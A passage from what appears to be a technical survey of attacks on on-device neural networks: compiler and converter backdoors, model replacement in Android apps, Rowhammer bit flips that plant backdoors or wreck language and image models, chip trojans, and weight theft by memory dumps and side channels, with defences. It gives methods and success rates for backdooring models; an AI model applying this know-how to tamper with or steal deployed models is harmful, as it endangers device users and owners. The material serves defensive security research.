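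*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) classifies reported failures in two ONNX converters. Most occurred while the converter was translating individual operations. The converter crashed in 56 per cent of cases and produced a wrong model in 33 per cent. These are shares of known failures and don't indicate how often conversion goes wrong. Crashes are easy to notice, but a developer finds a wrong model only by testing it.

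A hostile converter could add a trigger detector, as a hostile compiler can. The customer would have a better chance of finding the converter's detector, because the converted file still lists the model's operations, whereas a compiler may output only machine code.

### Evidence from phones

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia workstation GPU, so their results do not show how well it works on phones. But phones do have the differences it exploits. According to *Inference Latency Prediction at the Edge* (2022), TensorFlow Lite can choose different algorithms for the same operation on different phone GPUs.

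In practice, honest models seem to behave very consistently on phones:

- *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) reports identical predictions on five phones for images in PNG format. With JPEG images, two phones gave different results from the other three because they decoded the files differently, before the model ran.
- *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) reports equal accuracy on four phones and slightly different accuracy on a fifth.
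- Kasa and colleagues ran text classifiers on a Galaxy S25 and a Pixel 8a, and varied things such as the order of the texts and which ones the phone processed together. None of the 64 texts they tracked changed its label.

None of these studies used a model designed to exploit the differences. The attacked models on the server and workstation were also consistent on ordinary inputs, so consistency on a phone is not evidence of safety.

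Phones often compute with whole numbers, which may make the attack harder because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided the total fits in the available bits. When Kasa and colleagues ran 8-bit models with fixed scales on phones' ordinary processors, changing the other texts in the batch did not change a single bit of any output. But the scales and some functions in such models may still use floating-point numbers, and the rounding to 8 bits gives an attacker a much larger difference to exploit. Phones also use many different chips, and a threshold chosen for one may not work on another. A manufacturer that uses the same chip in all its cameras would be an easier target.

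### Defences

Comparing the model's outputs before and after compilation can catch faulty converters and many compiler bugs, and developers should do this on the actual device. The comparison does not catch either kind of backdoor unless the test inputs include the trigger.

Compiling the model with several tools has the same weakness if the customer compares the results only on test images. Running two versions on every real input would reveal a malicious compiler whenever somebody used the trigger, as long as the other compiler was not compromised. It would also reveal a model whose backdoor works with only one of the compilers, but not one whose backdoor works with both. Clifford and colleagues advise against using different compilers for different layers of one model, although this would take less computation than running two versions. The customer would then depend on more suppliers,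 and a backdoor in the first layer could be enough to compromise the model. They also suggest running each input twice, once with a little random noise that would destroy their trigger. This doubles the computation, which they consider too much for most phones, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.

Stricter arithmetic reduces the numerical differences that the attack on honest compilers exploits, but it does not protect against a hostile compiler. A compiler could add numbers in a fixed order, which is slower, or use more digits. Chen and colleagues found that their attack worked less well with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit or 16-bit ones. When Wang and colleagues raised the precision for language models that had already been attacked, the average success rate after compilation fell only from 85 to 77 per cent. However, the backdoor then also worked in most cases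 before compilation, when a customer has a better chance of finding it.

Fine-tuning on clean data before compilation upsets the careful balance between the original and compiled models. It reduced the attack's success rate to at most 2 per cent in tests by Wang and colleagues, and a single training step reduced the success rate of the attack by Möller and colleagues to 6 per cent or less. Fine-tuning was less effective in tests by Chen and colleagues, whose trigger still worked 18 to 24 per cent of the time on two models for which chance was 10 per cent, and 4.8 per cent of the time on one for which chance was 1 per cent.

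Reproducible builds are a defense against hostile compilers. Two parties compile the same model with the same compiler source code and settings, then check that the output files are identical. A difference would expose a compiler that had been tampered with on one party's machine. The method requires the compiler to make the same choices each time, but TVM can choose code by automatic tuning, so the parties would have to record and reuse those choices. PyTorch's compiler normally runs while the program is running and may leave no finished file to compare.

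Matching files do not rule out a backdoor in the compiler's source code, because both parties would reproduce it. Somebody has to read that code, and Clifford and colleagues warn that automatic analysis would not recognise their backdoor as a fault. Reproducible builds also cannot detect a model designed to become harmful when an honest compiler compiles it, since that compiler produces the same harmful program every time. For safety-critical products, Clifford and colleagues advise customers to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify. This advice would rule out any chip whose maker supplies only a closed compiler.

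## Altering a model after it reaches the device

Even when the trainer, quantization program and compiler are trustworthy, a customer can still end up with an altered model, because the model runs on devices that other people own and share. An attacker can replace the model's file, change the weights in the device's memory, or tamper with the chip before anyone buys the device. Replacing the file takes the least effort. Changing weights in memory usually requires a malicious program on the same machine, and tampering with the chip requires access to its design or manufacture.

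### Replacing the model in an app

An Android app is a compressed archive, and its models are often ordinary files inside it. Anyone who downloads the app can take a model out, change it and put it back. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, did this automatically, without any further training of the original model. They added a small second network that looks for a trigger in the input, and a few arithmetic operations that choose the output. If m is 1 when the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise,

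output = (1 − m) × original output + m × attacker's output

The researchers trained the detector on five photographs of the trigger, which they pasted onto ordinary pictures at random sizes and angles. The detector has about 30,600 weights, compared with 3.5 million in MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for phones. It does not depend on the original model's weights or training data, so an attacker can add it to many models.

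Thirty volunteers then photographed three kinds of trigger indoors, outdoors and in portraits.

| Trigger | Triggered photographs detected | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 98.0% |

The detector was 93.5 per cent accurate on photographs with and without the icon, a figure the paper's summary gives as a success rate. The attack itself succeeded closer to 89 per cent of the time with the icon and much less often with the other triggers. In five popular image classifiers, the addition lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points and took less than 2 milliseconds per picture.

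Li and colleagues also collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained models for TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite. They successfully replaced the model in 54 of these (46.6 per cent), including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. They counted a replacement as successful if the app still ran normally, so the trigger might not work in all 54. They demonstrated the trigger in three of the apps. A traffic-sign app read a marked stop sign as "no stopping", a face-recognition login mistook one person for another, and an app for blind people read a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. The antivirus programs on VirusTotal flagged none of the altered apps.

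Of the 62 apps that resisted the attack, 34 had protection against repackaging, such as a check of their own signature when they start. The attack failed on the other 28 only because the researchers' tool could not handle their file formats, inputs or number types, and a more complete tool could handle them.

DeepPayload leaves an extra branch in the model's structure, where an inspector could find it. Wei, Fan and colleagues avoided this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) by rebuilding trainable versions of models from apps and retraining them on poisoned pictures. They extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps. On the models they attacked, their success rate was on average 12.5 per cent higher than DeepPayload's. Their trigger is an invisible pattern that a program computes separately for each picture, so it is better suited to an attacker who can edit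 picture files than to one who can only hold something up to a camera.

### What signed apps and secure boot prevent

Every Android app carries its developer's signature, which covers the model files inside, and the phone rejects an update signed with a different key. An attacker who alters the model in a bank's app therefore cannot send the altered app to the bank's customers as an update. The attacker has to sign it with another key and persuade people to install it as a new app, usually from outside the official store.

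Secure boot protects the system software that a model runs on. When the device starts, code built into the chip checks the signature on the first program it loads, that program checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. This covers models that ship as part of the system, such as the person detector in a security camera. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances, which found secure boot practical but even the usual encryption for network connections too demanding. Because the connection may not protect an update to such a device, the update needs its own signature. It also needs a version number that the device checks. Without that check, an attacker could send an old model that the maker had signed before discovering a flaw in it.

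Despite these protections, people who install apps from unofficial sites or have switched off their phone's start-up checks may run an altered copy without any warning. If a thief steals the developer's signing key, everyone who uses the app is exposed.

Many apps also download their models after installation, and the app's signature does not cover those files. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace such a model in transit over the network, or in storage that other apps can write to. The developer can prevent this by signing the model separately and having the app check the signature each time it loads the file. The check covers only the file, so the weights can still change once they are in memory.

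### How Rowhammer flips bits

A running model's weights are in the device's main memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every cell at least once every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Reading a row of cells slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads the same rows often enough between two refreshes, some neighbouring cells lose so much charge that their bits flip. This fault, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to.

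Repeatedly activating a row flips bits more easily in newer memory because the cells are smaller and closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first flips took 139,000 activations of a row in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the later DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. A section of memory can activate rows about 700,000 times in 32 milliseconds.

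Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. The problem then seemed to have faded, until researchers showed in 2020 that they could defeat these circuits by spreading the reads over many rows (Google, 2021). The attacker still cannot choose which bits flip. Each memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells, so the attacker has to map them first and then get the right part of the model stored in them.

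The effect of a bit flip depends on how the model stores its weights. In an 8-bit whole number, the top bit counts for −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −123. The change is large, but −123 is still within the normal range of an 8-bit weight. A 32-bit floating-point number has a far wider range. Eight of its bits form an exponent, which sets the power of two, and flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸. A weight of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which overwhelms the other values in the network.

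### From ruined accuracy to backdoors

The early attacks destroyed a model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues cite a simulation in which almost half of a network's full-precision weights contained a bit that could cause serious damage if flipped on its own. Quantized networks were harder to damage, so attackers had to search for harmful combinations of bits. One such attack needed an average of 28 bit flips for ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

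GPUHammer caused this damage on the Nvidia RTX A6000, a graphics processor common in workstations and available in the cloud. Lin and colleagues found eight weak bits in the parts of its memory they tested, and used four of them against models. Two could line up with the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Flipping that bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.25 becomes 16,384.

A single flip of this kind cut the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71.3 to 0.1 per cent. This was the worst result in 50 attempts, each of which placed a different weight over the vulnerable bit, but eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in the other two bits changed a weight only slightly and did almost no harm. The attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia models, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

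A backdoor requires more careful changes because the model must still work on ordinary inputs. *TBT* (2019) presents the first method for planting one in a deployed model by flipping a few bits of its weights. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TBT needed 84 flips for ResNet-20 and that a later method, ProFlip, needed 12. Both methods assumed the attacker could flip any bit. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) then planted a backdoor on actual hardware with at most one intended flip per page, the 4-kilobyte unit in which an operating system allocates memory.

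Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. Their attack, OneFlip, looks for a 32-bit weight that can be raised to between 1 and 2 by flipping one exponent bit, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. This change is large enough to exploit but too small to disrupt the whole network. The attacker then computes a trigger that makes the signal entering that weight unusually strong. On four image datasets, the average attack success rate was 99.6 per cent and clean accuracy fell by 0.06 per cent. The attacker needs the exact weights, a few ordinary images and a program running on the same machine. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on quantized models.

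These success rates assume that only the intended bit flips. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.05 per cent of memory cells are weak. At that rate, a page of 32,768 bits would contain about 16 of them, and an attack on one could flip others. An unintended flip in an exponent could ruin the model and expose the attack.

ROBBIN, published in August 2026, therefore begins with a map of the victim's weak memory cells. It selects pages of the model and where to store them so that all the resulting flips together form a backdoor. On three DDR4 memory chips, the attack success rate was close to 90 per cent and clean accuracy stayed above 83 per cent. The researchers tested two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, at 8 and 32 bits. The attacker again needs to know the model and run a program on the same machine, and must also control where the operating system stores parts of the model.

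### BridgeHammer and shared memory

In many small devices and laptops, the main processor and the graphics processor share memory. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) showed in *BridgeHammer* that a program on the main processor can exploit this to corrupt a model running on the graphics processor. They used ROBBIN's method to design backdoors, which they tested on CIFAR-10.

| Network and precision | Accuracy before the attack | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success | Bits flipped |
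|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8 bits | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% | 70 |
| VGG-16, 8 bits | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% | 319 |
| ResNet-50, 8 bits | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 1,513 |
| ResNet-20, 32 bits | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 359 |
| VGG-16, 32 bits | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 496 |
| ResNet-50, 32 bits | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 1,701 |

Across the six configurations, the attack success rate averaged 88.9 per cent and clean accuracy averaged 86.3 per cent, about 6 points lower than before the attack. The 11-point loss in the last row might well make the model fail an acceptance test, but the customer ran that test before the attack, and few people measure accuracy again once a device is in use.

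The attacker needs a copy of the model, a map of the weak memory cells and a program on the same machine that can observe the victim's software and pause it twice while it prepares the model. On Linux, a program without special rights can normally pause only programs that belong to the same user, and Android gives each app a separate user identity. A hostile app on a phone would therefore need more than an app's usual rights to carry out this attack as designed.

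Wang and colleagues tested only a desktop computer with a 2017 Intel Core i7-8700 processor and 8 GB of DDR4 memory. They left Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are common in robots and cameras, to future work.

### Damaging a model without knowing its weights

Keeping the weights secret would hinder these backdoor attacks but does not prevent sabotage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes attacks that exploit the fact that a quantized model keeps some numbers at higher precision. These include the biases, constants that a layer adds to its sums, which 8-bit image classifiers often store as 32-bit whole numbers.

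If each step of a bias is worth 0.0001, flipping the bit that counts for 2³⁰ changes the bias by about 107,000, whatever its original value. One flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. In ResNet18, a random flip in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while one in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

The researchers carried out the attack, CoarseHammer, on an Intel server with DDR4 memory that had built-in protection against Rowhammer. They tested six image and speech classifiers, some small enough for microcontrollers, and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The attack took 24 to 32 seconds, and the median accuracy of all ten models fell to within 2.2 points of guessing. The language models' scores on MMLU fell from 57–63 per cent to 25 per cent, the score for choosing one of four answers at random.

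CoarseHammer requires a program running on the same machine as the model, vulnerable memory and knowledge of the model's architecture, but not the model file, the weights or any test data. It often still works if the owner keeps fine-tuning the model, because this changes the numbers' values but not which of them have high precision. The attack cannot plant a backdoor. Users would soon notice if a chatbot stopped making sense, but a brief failure might be enough for some attackers, such as a burglar who needs an alarm camera to fail for a few minutes.

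### Evidence from phones and small boards

Researchers have flipped bits on phones and small boards, but the experiments described here did not target a deep learning model. In 2016, a team used Rowhammer to take control of Android phones and found vulnerable memory in several Nexus and Galaxy phones. Two years later, another team used JavaScript in a browser to flip bits through a phone's graphics processor. *Half-Double* describes a successful attack on newer Chromebooks, whose LPDDR4x memory had both error correction and Rowhammer protection.

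The test closest to an ordinary edge device used a Raspberry Pi 4. In *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)*, Plin, Fauberteau and Nguyen (2025) ran a program on the board's graphics processor for more than 20 hours at a time and counted an average of 1,024 bit flips over five runs. They say the memory's error correction made such long runs necessary. The flips came in regularly spaced blocks of 32 rows, unlike the scattered pattern in most other studies, and the researchers call for more experiments.

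An attacker who can take over a phone's operating system can replace the model, and so does not need to flip carefully chosen weights. Flipping individual weights is probably a greater threat to edge servers that run programs for several customers, because an attacker can rent space on the server and spend weeks mapping its memory.

### Tampering with the chip before sale

A hardware trojan is a hidden circuit that an attacker adds to a chip during its design or manufacture. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put one into a commercial Xilinx accelerator, a processor for neural networks. When the accelerator ran a particular traffic-sign model, the trojan created a backdoor by replacing 30 of the model's weights with the attacker's values. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24 per cent and did not slow it down.

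The model's file and the copy in main memory stay clean, so a customer could examine both without finding the backdoor. But the attacker needs access to the chip's design or production and must know the target model to calculate the replacement weights. A supplier that makes both the accelerator and the camera around it would be well placed to do this.

### What the defences cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each small block of data. The usual kind repairs one flipped bit per block and detects two, but it can miss or wrongly repair three or more. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that error correction took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. It also reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12 per cent. A similar loss on a phone would lower the maximum speed of a 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters from about 40 tokens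 a second to 35.

Error correction would have stopped GPUHammer, but a stronger attack has since defeated that protection. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of bit flips on the A6000 from 16 to more than 114,000 per gigabyte. With error correction switched on, the attack still crashed the GPU about once an hour and could give an ordinary user full control of the system. A user with that control could alter any model on the machine, although the attack itself did not target one.

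A device can also compare a hash of the weights in its memory with one that the developer recorded in advance. Wang and colleagues added such a check just before the first inference, which would catch BridgeHammer's changes. It took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest 8-bit network and 206 milliseconds for the largest, which had 24.3 MiB of weights. At that speed, hashing a 1.5 GB language model would take about 12 seconds, although many phone processors have instructions that speed this up.

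A check before the first inference misses any flip that comes later, and repeating the check before every reply would add an unacceptable 12-second wait. The device could instead check the weights continuously in the background. If it spent 1 per cent of its time on this, covering the whole model would take 20 minutes, so an altered weight could stay in use for that long. The recorded hash and the checking program also have to be protected from the attacker.

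A hash of the weights does not cover the software that uses them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped a bit in the code of a shared library instead of in the model and evaded all the defences known at the time. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes a similar attack on programs that run language models. A thorough check would also have to cover the code in memory.

Encrypting the memory makes precise changes much harder. With a common method, one flipped bit turns a 16-byte block into random data when the processor decrypts it. An attacker who wanted to turn 0.75 into 1.5 would instead scramble four 32-bit weights. This should stop most of the backdoor attacks, but scrambling a block of biases could do as much damage as CoarseHammer.

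To detect the damage, the memory has to store a check value with each block. An eight-byte value for every 64 bytes would add 190 MB to the 1.5 GB model and increase the data the phone must fetch for every token by an eighth. Phones generally reserve this level of protection for small amounts of data, such as keys and fingerprints.

None of these measures would detect the trojan in the accelerator, because the weights in memory are correct and the circuit replaces them after they reach the chip. Comparing the accelerator's outputs with those of another supplier's chip would reveal the trojan only if the test inputs included the trigger, and comparing compilers has the same weakness.

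## Stealing a model from the device that runs it

A cloud service shows its users only a model's answers. Users can train an imitation on those answers, but the provider can limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious patterns and give less precise outputs. To run a model on a phone, the developer has to put a copy there, and has no control over who owns the phone. The owner can search the phone's storage, stop an app in the middle of a calculation, or open the case and hold a probe to the chip. Several attacks in the previous section require an exact copy of the victim's model, which an attacker can often get in one of these ways.

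### Reading the file or the memory

The easiest route is through the app's installation file, which anyone can unpack and search for files in known model formats.

A developer can block this route by encrypting the model, but the app has to decrypt the weights into memory before an ordinary processor can use them. An attacker who controls the phone can attach a monitoring program to the app, use the feature that needs the model, and copy the decrypted weights. Extra layers of encryption do not help, because the app has to remove them all. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed the extraction of models from five apps, two of which used encryption, and the slowest took 63 seconds.

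Several teams have measured how many Android apps leave their models unprotected. Xu and colleagues examined apps from Google Play in 2019, and *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun and colleagues, 2021) covered three app stores. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied Sun's method to apps published since 2020. Huang and colleagues looked only for models in TensorFlow Lite format.

| Study | Apps examined | Models found | Share without protection |
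|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | 16,500 | 211 | 42–61% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2021 | 46,753 | Models in 1,468 apps | 34–76%, depending on the store |
| Nayan and colleagues, 2024 | About 210,000 | 16,500, of which 3,000 were distinct | 49% (34% of distinct models) |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | 63,121 | 1,366 | 98% |

The first two rows are mostly of historical interest now, because the apps and the popular model formats have changed. Protection did not improve in the following years, and the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023 in the sample that Nayan and colleagues collected. Their figures also imply that each unprotected model appeared about eight times on average and each protected one about four times, so the models that developers reuse most tend to be the easiest to steal.

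Huang and colleagues recognised models partly by their file names, so they would have missed many that developers had encrypted and renamed. The 98 per cent in the last row therefore does not mean that protection had almost disappeared by 2025.

Extraction from memory has improved, at least for this format. Huang and colleagues tried the 2021 method on 21 encrypted models and recovered seven. Their version recovered 19, because it also followed the app's calls to the model and collected missing descriptions of the inputs and outputs.

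Reading a model from memory takes more work than unpacking files, because someone has to use each app until it loads the model. Nayan and colleagues tried the older tool on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable copy. Some apps blocked the monitoring program. Others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before running the model.

Even a complete model file may not be usable immediately, because the thief also has to work out how the app prepares an image or sentence for the model and what each output means.

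Most of the models Huang and colleagues found were smaller than 30 MB. A 4-bit language model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB, and developers may protect such expensive models more carefully than those in the survey.

### Measuring the chip from outside

Even if no software on a device can read the weights, an attacker may be able to recover them by taking physical measurements of the chip. The current in a chip depends partly on how many bits switch between 0 and 1, and this current produces a magnetic field that a small probe can detect. Physical traces that leak information about a computation, such as radiation, power use or timing, are called side channels.

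Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *BarraCUDA*, used this radiation to recover weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards. A network layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products a few at a time. In the simplest case, each step adds one product to the sum so far:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

The attacker knows the input xⱼ and has already worked out the previous sum sⱼ₋₁, so for every possible value of the weight wⱼ, the attacker can calculate the new sum and count the bits that would change when it replaces the old one. Suppose the old sum is 5, or 00101 in binary, and the input is 3. A weight of 2 would give a new sum of 11, or 01011, and change three bits. A weight of 4 would give 17, or 10001, and change two.

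A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values, and one measurement is far too noisy to tell them apart. The attacker repeats the measurement with many different inputs and calculates how closely the predictions for each candidate value match the measured signal. The correct value should match best.

The researchers removed each board's heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a probe beside small components next to the chip. An oscilloscope sampled the signal 10 billion times a second. The attacker also needs an identical board with known weights, to learn when each weight's signal appears.

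On the older board, the Jetson Nano, measurement took ten days and lining up the recordings took another day or two. This yielded 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a 16-bit image classifier called EfficientNet-B0. On the newer Orin Nano, which ran an 8-bit version, the two steps took a day each and yielded 316 parameters from the first layer.

Each weight then took five or six minutes of computation. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so one GPU would need about 60 years to recover them all. An attacker can divide the work among many GPUs. Horvath and colleagues could not recover the whole model themselves, but they thought a wealthy company or a government could.

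The weights in the later layers of an 8-bit model are harder to recover because the chip adds four products at once. The attacker would have to test about 4.3 billion combinations of four weights, or find inputs that make three of the products zero.

A wrongly recovered weight in an early layer also disrupts the predictions for later layers, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *SoK*, a survey of physical side channels, and concluded that it makes existing methods inefficient.

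*BarraCUDA* assumes that the attacker already knows the network's architecture. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architecture, but not the weights, of a network running on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks. They worked layer by layer, comparing the radiation from each layer with the signals of possible layers they had run themselves. This revealed every layer's settings, including its type, size and activation function, the simple function it applies to its results. The method was 99.91 per cent accurate. Nelson, a journalist writing for Dark Reading, put the cost of the equipment at many thousands of dollars.

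Learning the architecture alone is useful to an attacker, because CoarseHammer, the sabotage attack described in the previous section, doesn't require the weights. Side channels can also expose the user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used radiation from the same Google chip to recover the model's inputs, which on some devices are medical images or biometric data.

All of these attacks require a probe on or very near the device. This gives some protection to the inputs of a guarded camera, but much less to its model. If every camera of that type contains the same weights, the attacker can buy one and measure it at home.

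### What a thief can do with the model

The simplest use of a stolen model is to copy it into a rival product. Copying the file takes seconds, and the thief avoids the cost of collecting and labelling the data and training the model. A criminal could instead alter the model and put it back in the app, as described in the previous section.

White-box access also makes it easier to calculate adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial example works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The simplest method changes every part of an input x by a small amount ε:

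x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the input to make the answer worse. Suppose a label's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.01.

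An attacker may be able to fool an app's model without having its weights. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of On-Device Models*, compared the models in Android apps with public models to find the closest relative of each. They then calculated adversarial examples on the public models, and these fooled all ten apps they tested. Many developers build their models by fine-tuning a public one, and the result often has the same weaknesses as the original.

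A developer who reuses a public model this way therefore cannot rely on keeping the finished weights secret. Encryption may hide which public model the developer started from, but attackers can sometimes identify it from the app's outputs. Ten apps are a small sample. The method also requires a similar public model, so it should work less well on a model trained from scratch.

### Encryption and simple disguises

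Decrypting a model takes little time. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took 0.9 seconds to decrypt 8 GB of weights on a small computer with a Rockchip processor. Apple and Samsung provide tools for encrypting models in apps.

Encryption prevents somebody from collecting thousands of models automatically, but it does not stop a determined thief from reading a model out of the device's memory. Sun and colleagues found that some developers also undermine the encryption by shipping the key inside the app.

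Obfuscation makes a model harder to understand or use without fully hiding it. For example, a developer can convert the model into program code or remove the names of its parts. The tool MMGuard adds an extra input to the model, and the model gives wrong answers unless the app supplies a secret value there. But the app has to contain or receive that value, so an attacker who can monitor the app may be able to read it.

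### Scrambled weights and language models

A stronger kind of obfuscation combines an ordinary processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area like those in cloud servers. The protected area usually has too little memory and computing power to run a language model quickly, so several systems scramble the weights and let the ordinary processor do the large multiplications with the scrambled version. The protected area then corrects the results using a key that never leaves it.

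Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a paper from September 2026, showed that the scrambling in seven published systems follows one formula:

scrambled weights = (W + S + L) D Π

W is the table of original weights. S changes a few of its entries, and L adds a mask that the protected part can subtract with little computation. D multiplies each column by a secret number, and Π puts the columns in a secret order.

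The attack, called Collapse, relies on the owner having fine-tuned a public model. Suppose a column of the public model is (1, 2, 2) and fine-tuning changed it to (1.1, 2, 1.9). The scrambling triples it to (3.3, 6, 5.7) and moves it elsewhere in the table. It still points in almost the same direction as the public column, so the attacker can recognise it. The attacker then shrinks it to the public column's length and gets about (1.11, 2.02, 1.92), very close to the secret weights.

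Removing the mask L takes an extra step. Some systems change their keys regularly for better security, but each change gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights. The attacker can separate the mask from the weights by comparing at least four versions. S affects too few entries to hide a column's direction, and the attacker can replace most of the affected entries with those from the public model. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the recovered model on at most 1 per cent as many labelled examples as the owner used.

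Zhou and colleagues tested this on three language models and an image classifier, ranging from 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters. All the tasks involved classification, such as judging whether a film review was positive. Averaged over the tasks, the stolen models reached about 90 per cent accuracy against every scrambling scheme tested. An attacker with the unscrambled weights would have reached 91.1 per cent, and one who fine-tuned only the public model would have reached 62.5 per cent.

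The researchers proposed a new scheme that also mixes the columns and rows with one another, which hides their directions. It reduced the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2 per cent, no better than starting from the public model. But they tested it only against the original version of Collapse, and an attacker who knew about the scheme would adapt the attack. They do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

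Scrambling can also be slow. In a prototype on a computer with an Intel-style trusted execution environment, the new scheme took 903 milliseconds to run one of the 12 blocks of the language model BERT. The GPU's calculations took only 5 milliseconds, and most of the rest went on moving data between the GPU and the trusted environment and correcting the results. At that speed, all 12 blocks would take about 11 seconds. The best earlier scheme was no faster.

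### Ownership marks

A watermark, or ownership mark, can help a model's owner prove theft but does not prevent it. Huang and colleagues designed *THEMIS* so that an app store could watermark an app's models before publishing the app. The watermark is a deliberate backdoor that makes the model give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a secret pattern. If a suspicious app gives this answer for more than 40 per cent of images with the pattern, the store concludes that the app contains the stolen model. The test still works if the thief encrypts the copy, since it requires only the app's answers.

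The tool marked 327 of the 403 apps with TensorFlow Lite models, or 81 per cent. In laboratory tests with plenty of suitable images, the researchers' best method lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. When the store had no suitable images and had to create its own, accuracy fell by as much as 12.8 points.

The mark is also a risk to users. In one traffic-sign app, it made the model classify a stop sign bearing the secret pattern as "go straight". Anyone who discovered the pattern could put it on a real sign.

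A thief may also be able to remove the mark. When Huang and colleagues trained an imitation on the marked model's answers, the mark survived well enough to identify the copy. They did not test fine-tuning, because TensorFlow Lite files are read-only and do not support training. But *THEMIS* converts these files into editable ones, and its code is public, so a thief could do the same and then rebuild the model in a form that supports training.

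### Running the whole model in a protected area

The most thorough defence against software theft is to keep the whole model inside a trusted execution environment. Most phones have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor and memory into an ordinary side and a protected side. The phone's operating system runs on the ordinary side and cannot read protected memory.

Wang and colleagues measured the memory and time this would take without special preparation. They used an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which needs 8.4 GB of memory to run. Reserving that much permanently would take up more than a third of the memory of even a 24 GB phone. Freeing the memory and loading the model only when needed would delay its start by as much as 11.6 seconds. Processing a 512-token prompt would then take 164 seconds, because the protected side cannot normally use the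 NPU.

TZ-LLM, first described in November 2025, reduces both delays. It loads the weights in the order the model uses them, so calculation can begin before the last ones arrive. Afterwards it returns the memory to other apps, though it may keep some weights if there is room. It also lets the two sides take turns using the NPU. The protected side needs only about 1,000 lines of code for this, compared with about 60,000 for the full control software, so there is less code in which an attacker could find a flaw.

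In tests on an Orange Pi board with a Rockchip processor, TZ-LLM took on average 5 to 28 per cent longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loaded weights gradually, depending on the model and task. After that, it generated text 1 to 5 per cent more slowly. These slowdowns are modest, but the model still occupies all its usual memory while it runs.

TZ-LLM protects against malicious apps and a compromised operating system, but not against physical attacks or side channels. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so somebody with the right equipment could read the weights as they travel between the memory and the processor. An app developer can't simply install such a system, because it requires changes to the device's protected software. Huang and colleagues name poor support for third-party models as one reason few apps use this protection.

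### Hiding the physical signal

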